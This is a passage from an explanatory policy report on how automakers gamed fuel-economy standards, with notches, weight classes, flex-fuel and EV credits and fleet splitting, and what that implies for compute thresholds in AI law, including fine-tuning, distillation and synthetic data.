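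At the 1,520 kg threshold, they found 285 more configurations than predicted over eight years, for a total 3.75 times the prediction. The average weight gain there was 115 kg. At 2,020 kg, the total was 8.5 times the prediction. They estimated that the rules made about 10% of vehicles across the whole market heavier, by an average of 110 kg. The clusters are directly observed, but the 10% and 110 kg estimates also depend on the fitted curve.

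The added weight puts other road users at greater risk. Earlier research found that an extra 1,000 lb raises the chance of a vehicle being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points, so an extra 110 kg (about 240 lb) raises it by about 0.02 points. Valuing a life at $9.3 million, Ito and Sallee put the harm at about $2,000 for each affected car. They multiplied this by 10% of Japan's annual sales of 5 million cars to get a welfare loss of about $1 billion a year.

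That figure is much less certain than the evidence of bunching. The 10% is a share of model configurations, and some configurations sell far more than others. The calculation also omits the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. An earlier draft by Ito and Sallee put the annual loss at $686 million, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

A subsidy that began in 2009 provided another test. Buyers received $1,000 for a car that met the new target for its weight, or $700 if it was one of Japan's very small kei cars. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models from 2008 with their 2012 versions. Most ordinary cars that newly qualified had become both more fuel-efficient and heavier. Kei cars fell in a weight range where the targets were nearly flat, and most of those that qualified had become more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter. Kei car buyers may care more about fuel than other buyers,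 but the difference is what one would expect if the targets caused the weight gain.

### When weight-based targets save money

Despite this harm, weight-based targets can help by spreading the work of saving fuel more evenly. Ito and Sallee used car redesigns from 2008 to 2012 to estimate what it costs to change a car's weight and fuel economy. They then simulated three policies that each cut average fuel use by 0.76 litres per 100 km. One included credit trading, which lets makers that beat the standard sell their surplus to makers that miss it.

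| Simulated policy | Average change in weight | Average cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based targets, no trading | +33 kg | $1,843 |
| One target for all cars, no trading | None | $3,590 |
| One target for all cars, with trading | None | $731 |

With a single target and no trading, many light cars already comply and need no changes, while heavy cars need very expensive improvements. Weight-based targets require improvements from nearly every car, which halves the cost, even though added weight accounts for nearly 30% of what remains. A single target with trading spreads the improvements better still, since makers that can improve their cars cheaply do more and sell credits to the others, and no one gains by adding weight.

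The published version, Ito and Sallee (2018), compares the same costs and benefits. It found that weight-based targets cost less than a flat standard alone but twice as much as a flat standard with trading, according to High (2018), *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*. The working paper's simulations required every car to comply, whereas Japan and the United States apply the standard to each maker's average. Averaging evens out some of the costs within each company, so weight-based targets add less benefit in practice than the table suggests.

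CAFE allows trading between companies, so by this reasoning it does not need footprint targets to keep costs down. However, Kellogg finds in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty* that a target that adjusts to size can do better than a fixed one when regulators set standards years ahead without knowing what vehicles people will want. Kellogg also finds that the best amount of adjustment for fuel economy is probably small compared with current policy, which supports a flatter footprint curve more than the existing one.

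### The gas guzzler tax and the window sticker

Automakers also respond to steps in taxes based on fuel economy itself. The federal gas guzzler tax rises by several hundred dollars at set ratings. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 mpg and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4 mpg. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) examined cars subject to the tax from 1991 to 2009, when each step came at a rating ending in .5. It found 150 models with ratings ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 with ratings ending in .4. If the two endings were equally likely, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

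The tax disappears at 22.5 mpg, so a car that reaches this threshold avoids a $1,000 tax and the gas guzzler label. In data from 1998 to 2007, 82% of the cars within 1 mpg of the threshold were on the untaxed side, while the rest of the distribution predicted 57%. The economists found no similar clustering among cars too efficient to owe the tax, or among light trucks with ratings in the taxed range, which are exempt. These comparisons make it unlikely that engineering or the test procedure explains the pattern.

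Popular models were more likely to be on the lower-tax side of a step. This makes sense because a company can spread the cost of a redesign over more sales. Some changes, such as different tyres, low-friction lubricants or panels that smooth the airflow under the car, are small enough to make late in development. They save a little fuel, so they are not pure gaming, but the tax saving can be far out of proportion to the improvement.

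Thresholds affected fuel economy ratings even when no money depended on them. Window stickers show fuel economy in whole numbers, so a highway rating of 29.49 mpg is shown as 29 and a rating of 29.50 is shown as 30. Of 1,382 city ratings on either side of a rounding point, Sallee and Slemrod found 742 just above it, about 50 more than they expected. The clustering was stronger among the three big American carmakers.

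Canada shows how quickly companies can react. In March 2007 its government announced stepped taxes and rebates based on fuel economy, apparently surprising the industry. Most 2008 models went into production that autumn. Of the models that had been close to a better tax or rebate level and then changed fuel economy, 26 ended up at or just past the threshold and only 3 just short of it.

### Steps and slopes

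A step gives a large reward to products just short of it and nothing to the rest. At Japan's 1,520 kg threshold, 10 kg of extra weight could lower a car's target by 2.5 km per litre. If the target had fallen in a straight line over the 250 kg between thresholds, the same 10 kg would have lowered it by only 0.1 km per litre, but every car on the line would have had that small reward, including those far from a threshold.

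The theory in Ito and Sallee explains why the strength of the reward matters so much. Suppose that an easier target is worth v dollars per mpg to a maker, and that each extra square foot lowers the target by s mpg. The rule then acts like a subsidy of v × s dollars per square foot. If r is the amount by which size responds to each dollar of subsidy, the loss per vehicle is approximately:

loss = ½ × r × (v × s)²

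The loss grows with the square of the subsidy, so a curve half as steep causes about a quarter of the loss. The loss also grows with r, so an attribute that makers can change easily is a poor basis for a target.

Sallee and Slemrod make a similar calculation for the gas guzzler tax, whose steps average $800 per mpg. A car that is 0.1 mpg short of a step can save $800 by improving 0.1 mpg, or $8,000 per mpg. A car that has just passed a step saves nothing from the same improvement. If an extra 1 mpg is worth $800 to society, the steps reward some improvements that cost up to ten times their value and discourage others that would be cheap. The economists estimated that late adjustments to reach a step caused a net loss of $10.50 per car in the taxed range, while a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70. These estimates are calculated from the observed ratings and assume that the average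 tax matches the social value of saving fuel.

A slope avoids the most wasteful changes but does not remove the incentive to make vehicles bigger. In EPIC's *Fuel standards are supersizing our vehicles*, Ito argues that the smooth American curve has the same incentive structure as Japan's steps but would not produce clusters. The direction of the incentive is the same, although no American vehicle gains as much from a tiny change. The effect is also harder to measure when there are no clusters of vehicles to count.

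Compute thresholds in AI law are steps, so if AI developers respond as automakers did, any bunching should appear just below the threshold, mostly among developers who already planned to use about that much compute.

### Predicted and actual growth in the United States

In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) used a simulation because there were no clusters to count and there was little experience of the new standards. In their model, competing automakers could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology or give up some acceleration for better fuel economy. Estimates of what buyers want vary widely, so they ran the model with a range of preferences for size and acceleration.

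Average footprint grew by 1 to 16 square feet in 20 of the 21 scenarios, according to Science & Enterprise. That growth, of 2% to 32%, lowered the fleet's fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. In the remaining scenario, buyers cared little about size and a great deal about acceleration. In *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), a University of Michigan press release, Skerlos compares the extra emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants. Whitefoot suggested that regulators could reduce the incentive by flattening the curve, so that targets fall less as vehicles grow.

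The average footprint of new American vehicles rose by about 4% between 2011 and 2022, Resources reports, which is near the bottom of the simulated range. Some of the increase came from the shift towards light trucks, which tend to be larger than cars, so individual models may have grown by less. The 4% doesn't measure the rule's effect, because no one can observe what automakers would have built without it. The large increases in some simulations have not happened, but a small effect remains plausible.

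Resources also compares the rule's reward with what buyers will pay. Under 2022 credit values, enlarging a vehicle from 45 to 55 square feet earned its maker about $2,700 in credits, if fuel economy stayed the same. Buyers valued the extra size at about $12,000. Demand was clearly the larger incentive, but this doesn't mean it caused four-fifths of the growth. Larger vehicles cost more to build, and a maker that already offers the size it finds most profitable may still make the vehicle larger for another $2,700. In practice the credit gain would be smaller, because a larger vehicle usually burns more fuel.

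### Slower technical progress

Automakers may also add weight instead of developing better technology. Konishi and Managi tested this in *Do Regulatory Loopholes Distort Technical Change?* using Japanese models launched between 2004 and 2012, excluding hybrids, diesels and electric cars. When Japan revised its standards in 2007, it divided the old weight classes into narrower ones. The fuel economy target fell steeply with added weight in some of the new classes and much less in others.

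The researchers compared models in the steep and shallow classes before and after the change, and separated models that faced demanding new targets from the rest. They also controlled for weight, horsepower and torque, because a heavier car burns more fuel with the same engine, which could otherwise look like a lack of technical progress.

Each one-unit increase in their measure of steepness reduced the improvement in fuel economy by 13 to 19 percentage points and increased vehicle weight by 12 points. They suggest that makers had less reason to invest in fuel-saving technology where adding weight made the target much easier to meet. These results come from observed vehicles, but the causal claim depends on the comparison groups being alike in other ways.

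Konishi and Managi calculate that 19 points is about a third of the technical progress in Japanese cars over those eight years. This is the effect of one unit of steepness, not the total loss from the weight classes. It still suggests that studies of weight alone understate the harm from the rules. A maker can remove surplus weight at the next redesign, but it takes longer to catch up on engine technology that it did not develop.

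## What did fleet averaging and credits let automakers do?

Fleet averaging lets an automaker save fuel wherever saving it costs least. Suppose a maker sells equal numbers of pickups and small cars, and a rule requires each vehicle to use half a gallon less per 100 miles. The change costs $300 on the pickup and $1,200 on the small car, which is already efficient, so the maker spends $1,500 per pair. If saving a second half gallon on the pickup costs $500, a maker that can average will save the whole gallon on the pickup for $800 and leave the small car unchanged. If buyers drive both vehicles equally far, averaging saves the same amount of fuel for about half the money.

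Averaging also lets an automaker offset a vehicle that misses its target with one that beats it. This is fair when the vehicle that beats its target saves as much fuel as its rating implies. But automakers found ways to earn the offset without saving fuel, and Congress and regulators deliberately gave them others.

### Foreign parts for an American sedan

In 1975 Congress worried that U.S. automakers would meet CAFE by importing small cars instead of building them, so it split each maker's passenger cars into domestic and imported fleets. Each fleet had to meet the standard separately. Under the U.S. Code, a car is domestic if at least 75% of its cost to the maker comes from value added in the United States or Canada. Congress later added Mexico. A car assembled in North America can therefore count as an import if enough of its parts come from elsewhere.

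Ford used this test for the Crown Victoria, a large V8 sedan assembled in Ontario. For model year 1992 it replaced enough North American parts with foreign ones to bring the car below 75%, which moved it into the imported fleet. That fleet also contained very efficient small cars, such as the Korean-built Festiva.

Suppose a maker's domestic fleet has 900,000 cars that average 27.8 mpg and 100,000 large sedans that get 24 mpg. The fleet averages 27.4 mpg and misses the standard of 27.5. Its imported fleet has 100,000 small cars that get 35 mpg, well above the standard. If the sedans count as imports instead, the domestic average rises to 27.8 mpg and the imported average falls to 28.5, so both fleets comply even though the cars burn as much fuel as before.

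Cheaper foreign parts might explain some of Ford's decision, but other automakers explicitly linked such decisions to CAFE. Volkswagen began building cars in the United States in the 1970s and, according to NHTSA (2004), limited the American and Canadian parts in them even where those parts might have been cheaper. The rule separating domestic and imported fleets was meant to protect American jobs, but it gave Volkswagen a reason to buy fewer American parts, because its American-built cars were more efficient than its other models and the company needed them in its imported fleet.

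Congress responded in 1980 by letting some foreign makers apply to combine their two fleets. NHTSA had to approve an application unless it found that doing so would reduce American employment in the industry. Nissan applied in 2004, when a change in the treatment of Mexican parts was about to move its efficient, Mexican-built Sentra into the domestic fleet. Nissan's imported fleet had averaged 27.4 mpg in model year 2003, just short of the standard, and losing the Sentra would lower that average further. The company warned that it might have to replace American parts in one of its models with foreign ones, a practice NHTSA calls "recontenting".

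The United Auto Workers union and the three Detroit makers objected that Nissan had known about the change for ten years and would gain an unfair advantage. The law allowed NHTSA to consider only the effect on jobs. It concluded that refusing Nissan's request would probably lead to more job losses than granting it, and let Nissan combine its fleets for model years 2006 to 2010. Congress had barred makers from earning or using credits while they had such an exemption.

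### Credit for a fuel that few drivers bought

The Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988 created a larger opening. It rewarded makers for flexible-fuel vehicles, which can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of up to 85% ethanol. CAFE gave each one a special rating:

credited mpg = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ petrol mpg + 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ E85 mpg)

The formula assumes that drivers cover half their miles on E85, and it counts each gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons of fuel, roughly its petrol content. A pickup that gets 20 mpg on petrol and 15 mpg on E85 is therefore credited with 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.005) = 33.3 mpg, even if its owner only ever fills it with petrol. But Congress capped the gain at 1.2 mpg for each fleet.

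Few drivers used E85. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, about 75% of owners in one survey did not know their vehicles could run on it. Makers sold 87% of flexible-fuel vehicles in states where no more than 1% of filling stations carried the fuel. Vehicles sold for the same price with or without the feature, which suggests that makers were not adding it to please buyers. This practice came closer to pure gaming than any other in CAFE's history, although Congress had encouraged it in the hope that more vehicles would lead to more E85 pumps.

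Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, used the flexible-fuel loophole to estimate what it costs automakers to improve real fuel economy. Automakers know this cost, but outsiders do not. The cost of flexible-fuel equipment is much easier to observe, at roughly $100 to $200 per vehicle. If a maker could improve real fuel economy for less than the loophole cost, it would do so. If the improvement cost more, it would add flexible-fuel vehicles until it reached the cap. A maker that uses the loophole but stops short of the cap should therefore face about the same cost either way.

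Flexible-fuel equipment lowers the counted fuel use of the pickup above from 0.05 to 0.03 gallons per mile. Raising a fleet of these pickups from 20 to 21 mpg requires an average reduction of 0.0024 gallons per mile, so the maker has to equip about 12% of them. At $100 to $200 per equipped pickup, the 1 mpg gain costs $12 to $24 per vehicle across the whole fleet. Using real data, Anderson and Sallee estimated that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost makers $9 to $27 per vehicle. The fine for missing the standard by 1 mpg was $55 per vehicle at the time.

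The estimate depends on the assumption that automakers minimised their costs. Jacobsen notes that they did not fully use the loophole, even though it was cheap. By Anderson and Sallee's reasoning, this implies that real improvements were cheap too. It could also mean that automakers couldn't change production plans quickly or feared criticism, in which case real improvements may have cost more than $27. The estimate also applies to a small tightening of that period's lenient standards, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of reaching 50 mpg.

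The extra fuel use is easier to bound. A maker that used the full allowance could meet a 27.5 mpg standard with cars that actually averaged 26.3 mpg. Over 150,000 miles, each car would burn about 250 gallons more than one that met the standard. Congress later phased out the CAFE credit, which ended after model year 2019. The EPA's parallel greenhouse gas rules, which began in model year 2012, dropped their version sooner. From model year 2016, those rules weighted emissions by the fuel that drivers actually used, according to DieselNet.

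### How an electric car can raise petrol use

Electric vehicles (EVs) burn no petrol, so a high rating seems more reasonable for them. Under CAFE, the Department of Energy (DOE) sets a conversion factor that turns an EV's electricity use into an equivalent mpg figure. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Checks the Box on Its Legal Requirement to Set CAFE Standards* put that figure at around 300 to 400 mpg for 2027.

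Much of that figure came from the ethanol rule. To match the treatment of E85, DOE's formula multiplied an EV's rating by a "fuel content factor" of 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7, although electricity contains neither ethanol nor petrol. Without the factor, an EV rated at 350 mpg under the formula used up to model year 2026 would have been rated at about 52 mpg.

The EPA's greenhouse gas rules were even more generous. They counted an EV as emitting nothing, up to a sales limit in the early years. From model year 2017, they also counted each EV as two vehicles, which regulators call a multiplier.

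Suppose a maker sells 100 vehicles that must average 40 mpg, and each travels 100 miles. If all 100 run on petrol, they can burn 100 × 100 ÷ 40 = 250 gallons. If EVs replaced ten of them and the other 90 stayed at 40 mpg, the fleet would burn 225 gallons, a saving of 25. But the EVs' ratings raise the fleet average, so the maker can sell less efficient petrol vehicles and still meet the standard.

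| How the rule counts each of the ten EVs | Average the 90 petrol vehicles need | Petrol the fleet can burn |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle at 52 mpg | 39.0 mpg | 231 gallons |
| One vehicle at 350 mpg | 36.4 mpg | 247 gallons |
| One vehicle that uses no fuel | 36.0 mpg | 250 gallons |
| Two vehicles that use no fuel | 32.7 mpg | 275 gallons |

In the last case, the rule counts the fleet as 110 vehicles, which may burn 110 × 100 ÷ 40 = 275 gallons. The EVs use no petrol, so the 90 petrol vehicles can burn all 275 gallons, 10% more than the fleet would use with no EVs. Without the multiplier, averaging could still cancel the whole saving from the EVs, but the fleet could not exceed 250 gallons. Economists call this kind of offset "leakage".

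*Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2016) calculated the effect under the actual federal rules. According to Government Technology, it found that each sale of an alternative-fuel vehicle increased fleet petrol use by up to 7,000 gallons and carbon dioxide emissions by up to 60 tons, depending on the vehicle. The effect for EVs peaked in 2017, when the incentives were largest. In the example above, each double-counted EV permits an extra 2.5 gallons per 100 miles, or 3,750 gallons over 150,000 miles, well within that range. Jenn and colleagues add that the true effects may be 30 to 40% larger, because the laboratory tests behind the ratings are optimistic.

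These calculations show what the rules permitted, and they hold only if makers used the leeway. A maker that would have beaten the standard anyway has no need to sell less efficient vehicles when it sells an EV. Where the standard does bind, other policies that promote EVs can make the leakage worse. For example, a state that requires makers to sell more EVs also lets them sell more inefficient petrol vehicles in other states. *Alternative-fuel-vehicle policy interactions increase U.S. greenhouse gas emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2019) examined such combinations and found that they raise emissions.

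The multiplier was a temporary measure to help bring a new technology to market. If early sales made later EVs cheaper, the long-run fuel savings could plausibly have exceeded the extra fuel burned. But a purchase subsidy could have served the same purpose without loosening the standard for petrol vehicles.

Regulators can also offset leakage by setting a tighter standard that anticipates EV sales. NHTSA took EVs into account in its 2020, 2022 and 2024 rules, according to Sidley's *Department of Transportation Proposes Dramatic Rollback of Corporate Average Fuel Economy*. But the statute bars the agency from considering the fuel economy of EVs when it sets standards, and in June 2025 NHTSA (2025) adopted a stricter reading of that prohibition, which also covers credit trading. Automakers still count EVs in their averages. Under this reading, NHTSA can't tighten the standard to offset the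 slack that the law requires it to give automakers.

EV ratings have become less generous. A federal appeals court ruled in September 2025 that DOE had no authority to include the fuel content factor, and DOE removed it effective 19 February 2026. CBT News reports that DOE removed the factor immediately instead of phasing it out. DOE plans further changes to the formula, so the ratings may change again. In the example, cutting the rating from 350 to 52 mpg preserves 19 of the 25 gallons that the EVs could save, compared with 3 before. An administration hostile to EV incentives thus prevented much of the loss, although it was also weakening the standards themselves.

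### Banking, trading and pooling

A maker that beats its CAFE standard earns one credit per vehicle for each 0.1 mpg above the standard. It can use these credits to cover a shortfall in the previous three years or the next five. In 2007, Congress also allowed makers to move credits between their own fleets, within limits, and to sell them to other makers. The Mackinac Center points out that this gave companies such as Toyota and Honda, which usually beat the standard, a reason to keep improving. Makers that found improvements expensive could buy credits instead, which is why trading made a single standard so much cheaper to meet in Ito and Sallee's simulations.

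Trading credits one for one would have weakened the standard, because the fuel saved by each additional mpg depends on the starting mpg. Going from 40 to 41 mpg saves 0.06 gallons per 100 miles, while going from 20 to 21 saves 0.24. If a maker of small cars sold its surplus credits to a maker of large trucks on those terms, the extra fuel burned by the trucks would be about four times what the cars had saved. NHTSA therefore adjusts credits when they move between makers or fleets, so that the extra fuel burned roughly equals the fuel saved.

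The European Union allows a closer arrangement, in which automakers form a pool that counts as a single manufacturer under its limits on average carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre. In 2019 Fiat Chrysler, whose average was well above its coming target, formed a pool with Tesla. Press reports put the price in the hundreds of millions of euros. Without the pool, Fiat Chrysler faced a fine of €95 per car sold for each gram over the target.

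At a fine of €95 per car for each g/km over the target, a maker that sells one million cars averaging 105 g/km against a target of 95 would owe €950 million. If EVs count as zero, it can avoid the fine by pooling with a company that sells about 105,000 of them. In 2020 the EU also counted each EV as two cars, within a cap, which would reduce the number needed to about 53,000. This example ignores that the real targets vary with the weight of the cars. Fiat Chrysler merged with the French maker PSA in 2021 to form Stellantis, which said it could meet the target with its own EVs and no longer needed to pool with Tesla.

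Fiat Chrysler arguably paid for permission to sell the same cars. Tesla would have sold many of its EVs without the deal, so Europe's emissions were probably higher than if Fiat Chrysler had met its target alone. But the pool still had to meet the target, and the payment rewarded Tesla for making clean cars. A regulator that wants lower emissions can tighten the target and keep the pooling. In the example, the double counting does more harm because it lets 53,000 EVs count as much toward the target as 105,000 otherwise would.

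The same reasoning separates CAFE's useful flexibilities from its harmful ones. Averaging and trading let automakers save fuel where it costs least, and banking lets them choose when to save it, so each can lower costs without reducing the total savings that the standard requires. Flexible-fuel credits and EV multipliers gave automakers credit for fuel they hadn't saved. Moving a model between the domestic and imported fleets is harder to classify. It creates no false savings, but it lets an automaker avoid an improvement that one of its fleets would otherwise have needed, and it defeats the purpose of having two fleets, which was to protect jobs. If Congress had never divided the fleets, the origin of the Crown Victoria's parts would not have affected compliance.

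### The end of penalties

All these practices were valuable because missing the standard cost money. Under CAFE, unlike under the EPA's greenhouse gas rules, an automaker could pay a fine instead of complying. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine to zero, and NHTSA told automakers it would not collect fines for model year 2022 or later.

A credit is normally worth no more to a buyer than the fine it avoids. At the former rate of $17 per vehicle for each 0.1 mpg of shortfall, a maker that fell 1 mpg short on a million vehicles owed $170 million. It would have paid up to that amount for credits, for flexible-fuel equipment when that still counted, or for the extra ground clearance that turned crossovers into light trucks. With the fine at zero, none of these saves it anything in fines. Tesla, which earned about $2.8 billion from selling regulatory credits of all kinds in 2024, had the most to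 lose. Its shares fell when the government announced its final fuel economy rule in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). Lost credit sales may not be the only reason, since weaker rules may also reduce demand for EVs.

Most of the other rules that could have kept pressure on automakers are gone too. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the agency's vehicle greenhouse gas standards in February. NPR reports that the federal government has also revoked the waivers that let California set its own stricter pollution rules.

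The December 2025 proposal would also have abolished trading, which NHTSA argued had produced a "windfall" for companies that make only EVs. Automakers could have used purchased credits up to model year 2027, and after that only credits they had earned themselves. Sidley observed that abolishing trading mattered much less once Congress had removed the fines, because traded credits would lose most of their value before the programme closed.

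The final rule amends the federal regulation on credits, and NHTSA refers in its summary to changes in "other compliance pathways", but does not say there whether trading ends in model year 2028, as proposed. ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) reports that the new vehicle classes begin in 2030, not in 2028 as proposed. Since NHTSA changed that date, it is safest to treat the 2028 end date for trading as a proposal.

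The Department of Transportation said that the new classes would "eliminate the incentive to add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes". The zero fine had already removed most of that incentive more than a year earlier, along with most of the financial reason to comply. Without a fine to avoid, an automaker has little to gain from classifying a crossover as a truck, or from fitting it with a better engine unless buyers will pay for the fuel saved. Suspending fines under an AI law similarly weakens the incentive both to game the law and to comply with it, so a lack of gaming in South Korea during its grace period on fines would be weak evidence that its compute threshold is well designed.

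Automakers still have some reasons to comply even when the fine is zero. The standards are still law, and American automakers have generally treated missing them as a violation, not a business expense. According to Bloomberg, Ford told NHTSA that it had never paid a CAFE penalty and warned of $1 billion in fines under a stricter proposal. A company with that attitude may keep complying, and may keep using loopholes to do so.

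Makers must also consider that a later Congress could restore the fines, because a new vehicle takes years to develop and then stays on sale for years, and credits last for five years. If a maker sees a one in four chance that the $17 fine will return while a credit is still valid, the credit is worth up to $4.25. Lower standards reduce that value because they leave more makers with a surplus. In its proposal, NHTSA expected the industry to average 41.5 mpg in model year 2031 against a requirement of 34.5. With so many credits for sale and so few makers short of the standard, restoring the fine would do little to raise the price of credits.

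## Can a developer stay under a per-model threshold without building a weaker model?

A developer can stay under the threshold without building a weaker model if some of the computation that makes the model capable does not count, or if the developer finds a method that needs less computation for the same result. Better accounting rules can add the uncounted computation to the total, but they cannot correct for a more efficient method, because the computation it saves never took place.

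Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training uses 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer then adds reinforcement learning that uses another 10% as much compute. If that compute counts toward the same model, the total is 1.056 × 10^25 FLOP and the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

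The reinforcement learning counts toward the model's total, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers generally must count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its parameters. They must estimate the total before the main training run begins, so a plan that includes the reinforcement learning puts the model over the threshold from the start. A provider that expects to stay under the threshold must keep tracking the total throughout development.

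The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology changes. The threshold itself was also in dispute by April 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

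### Training after the main run

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model, and using extra computation when the model is in use. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. A developer with a model just under the threshold could keep training it on general data and argue that the extra operations don't count.

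Some earlier American rules left room for that argument. Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning in its threshold. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) closed this gap by adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". If the example model had used ten times as much compute, or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the same 10% of reinforcement learning would take it over California's threshold.

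Nearly every commercial model goes through some training of this kind, so it is an ordinary engineering choice. Developers can use it to game the threshold only if the rule doesn't count it.

Pistillo and Villalobos would not count every operation, however. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Under the scaling law they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. The losses in their data had a standard deviation of about 1%, so they took a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. The compute needed for that, as a multiple of the original, is:

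0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an extra 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

Under this rule, the reinforcement learning in the example would not count, and the model would stay below the EU's line. This exclusion is hard to defend, because the 15% figure comes from adding more general training, while reinforcement learning can improve particular abilities much faster. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model with additional training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute for the reasoning training. Some of the gain came from letting o1 work longer on each answer, so the comparison overstates the effect of the training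 alone.

An operation in one stage of training can add far more capability than an operation in another, which is the first of three problems Epoch identifies with compute metrics. Counting the reinforcement learning puts the example model over the threshold only because it was already close. A model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of general training and the same 10% addition would remain far below the threshold, even if the addition greatly improved its reasoning. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight, but researchers do not yet know how much.

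### Learning from a larger model

Suppose instead that the developer trains the 200-billion-parameter model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher has 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The student's abilities then depend on the compute used to train both models and to generate the teacher's outputs.

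The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total. It does not exempt the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, so this probably counts under the general rule. Generating them takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^12 per token for this teacher. The student has room for only 4 × 10^23 more operations, which the teacher would use up after 200 billion tokens. Processing all 8 trillion tokens would take the teacher 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The exemption is therefore less generous than it first appears, at least for a student that learns from a large teacher throughout its training.

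Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the count for a distilled model includes the compute used to make the original. That conflicts with the list of exemptions but has some support elsewhere in the guidelines. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from the next.

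If a student is a later stage of its teacher, the two are one model and the teacher's classification covers both. A student with its own large training run, as in the example, looks more like a new model. A developer that makes a student by removing parameters from the teacher has a weaker case for the exemption, because the training that produced the reused parameters counts toward the threshold.

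There is a sensible reason to leave out the teacher's compute: a company may use one teacher to make a dozen students, including one small enough to run on a phone. Counting the teacher would put every student above 10^26 FLOP, even if the smallest was no more dangerous than other phone-sized models. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to distil. The UK government's *AI insights model distillation* says distilled models typically use 80% to 95% less computing than large frontier models. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

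A developer could use the same technique to game the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that falls below. This would help the developer less in California than in the EU, because under SB 53 a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A large frontier developer must have a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It might still avoid a transparency report for the student, unless the student counts as a "substantially modified version" of the teacher.

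In the EU, a provider's duties depend on whether it places a model on the market. The European Commission counts a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if the process it is used for is essential to a product or service for others. Using an internal model to train a student model for sale might qualify, but the Commission does not give that example.

The compute savings from distillation are uncertain. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models used 60% less compute to match ordinary ones. At that rate, the student in the example would match an ordinary model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. They adopt a larger saving of up to about tenfold, at which the student would match a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That figure is based partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, but a smaller student may also be less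 capable. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates had other purposes.

They propose that a law either cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold by the amount of compute that reuse saves, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The lower threshold would create a severe notch, because a developer with a model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take on the full set of duties by adding one small batch of teacher outputs.

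New York's legislature found a narrower solution. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The teacher had to have used more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so the Act would have covered the student in the example, which would cost about $10 million. A phone-sized student would have been exempt. The amended Act uses nearly the same definition as SB 53, which has no separate test for distilled models. The amendment made compliance simpler for companies in both states, but it removed a rule that addressed distillation directly while exempting the smallest models.

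### Synthetic data and reward models

A larger model can also write text for a smaller one to train on. Microsoft used GPT-4o to produce training material for its phi-4 model, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share. If the developer in the example used a quarter as much compute on synthetic data as on its main run, that would add 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25.

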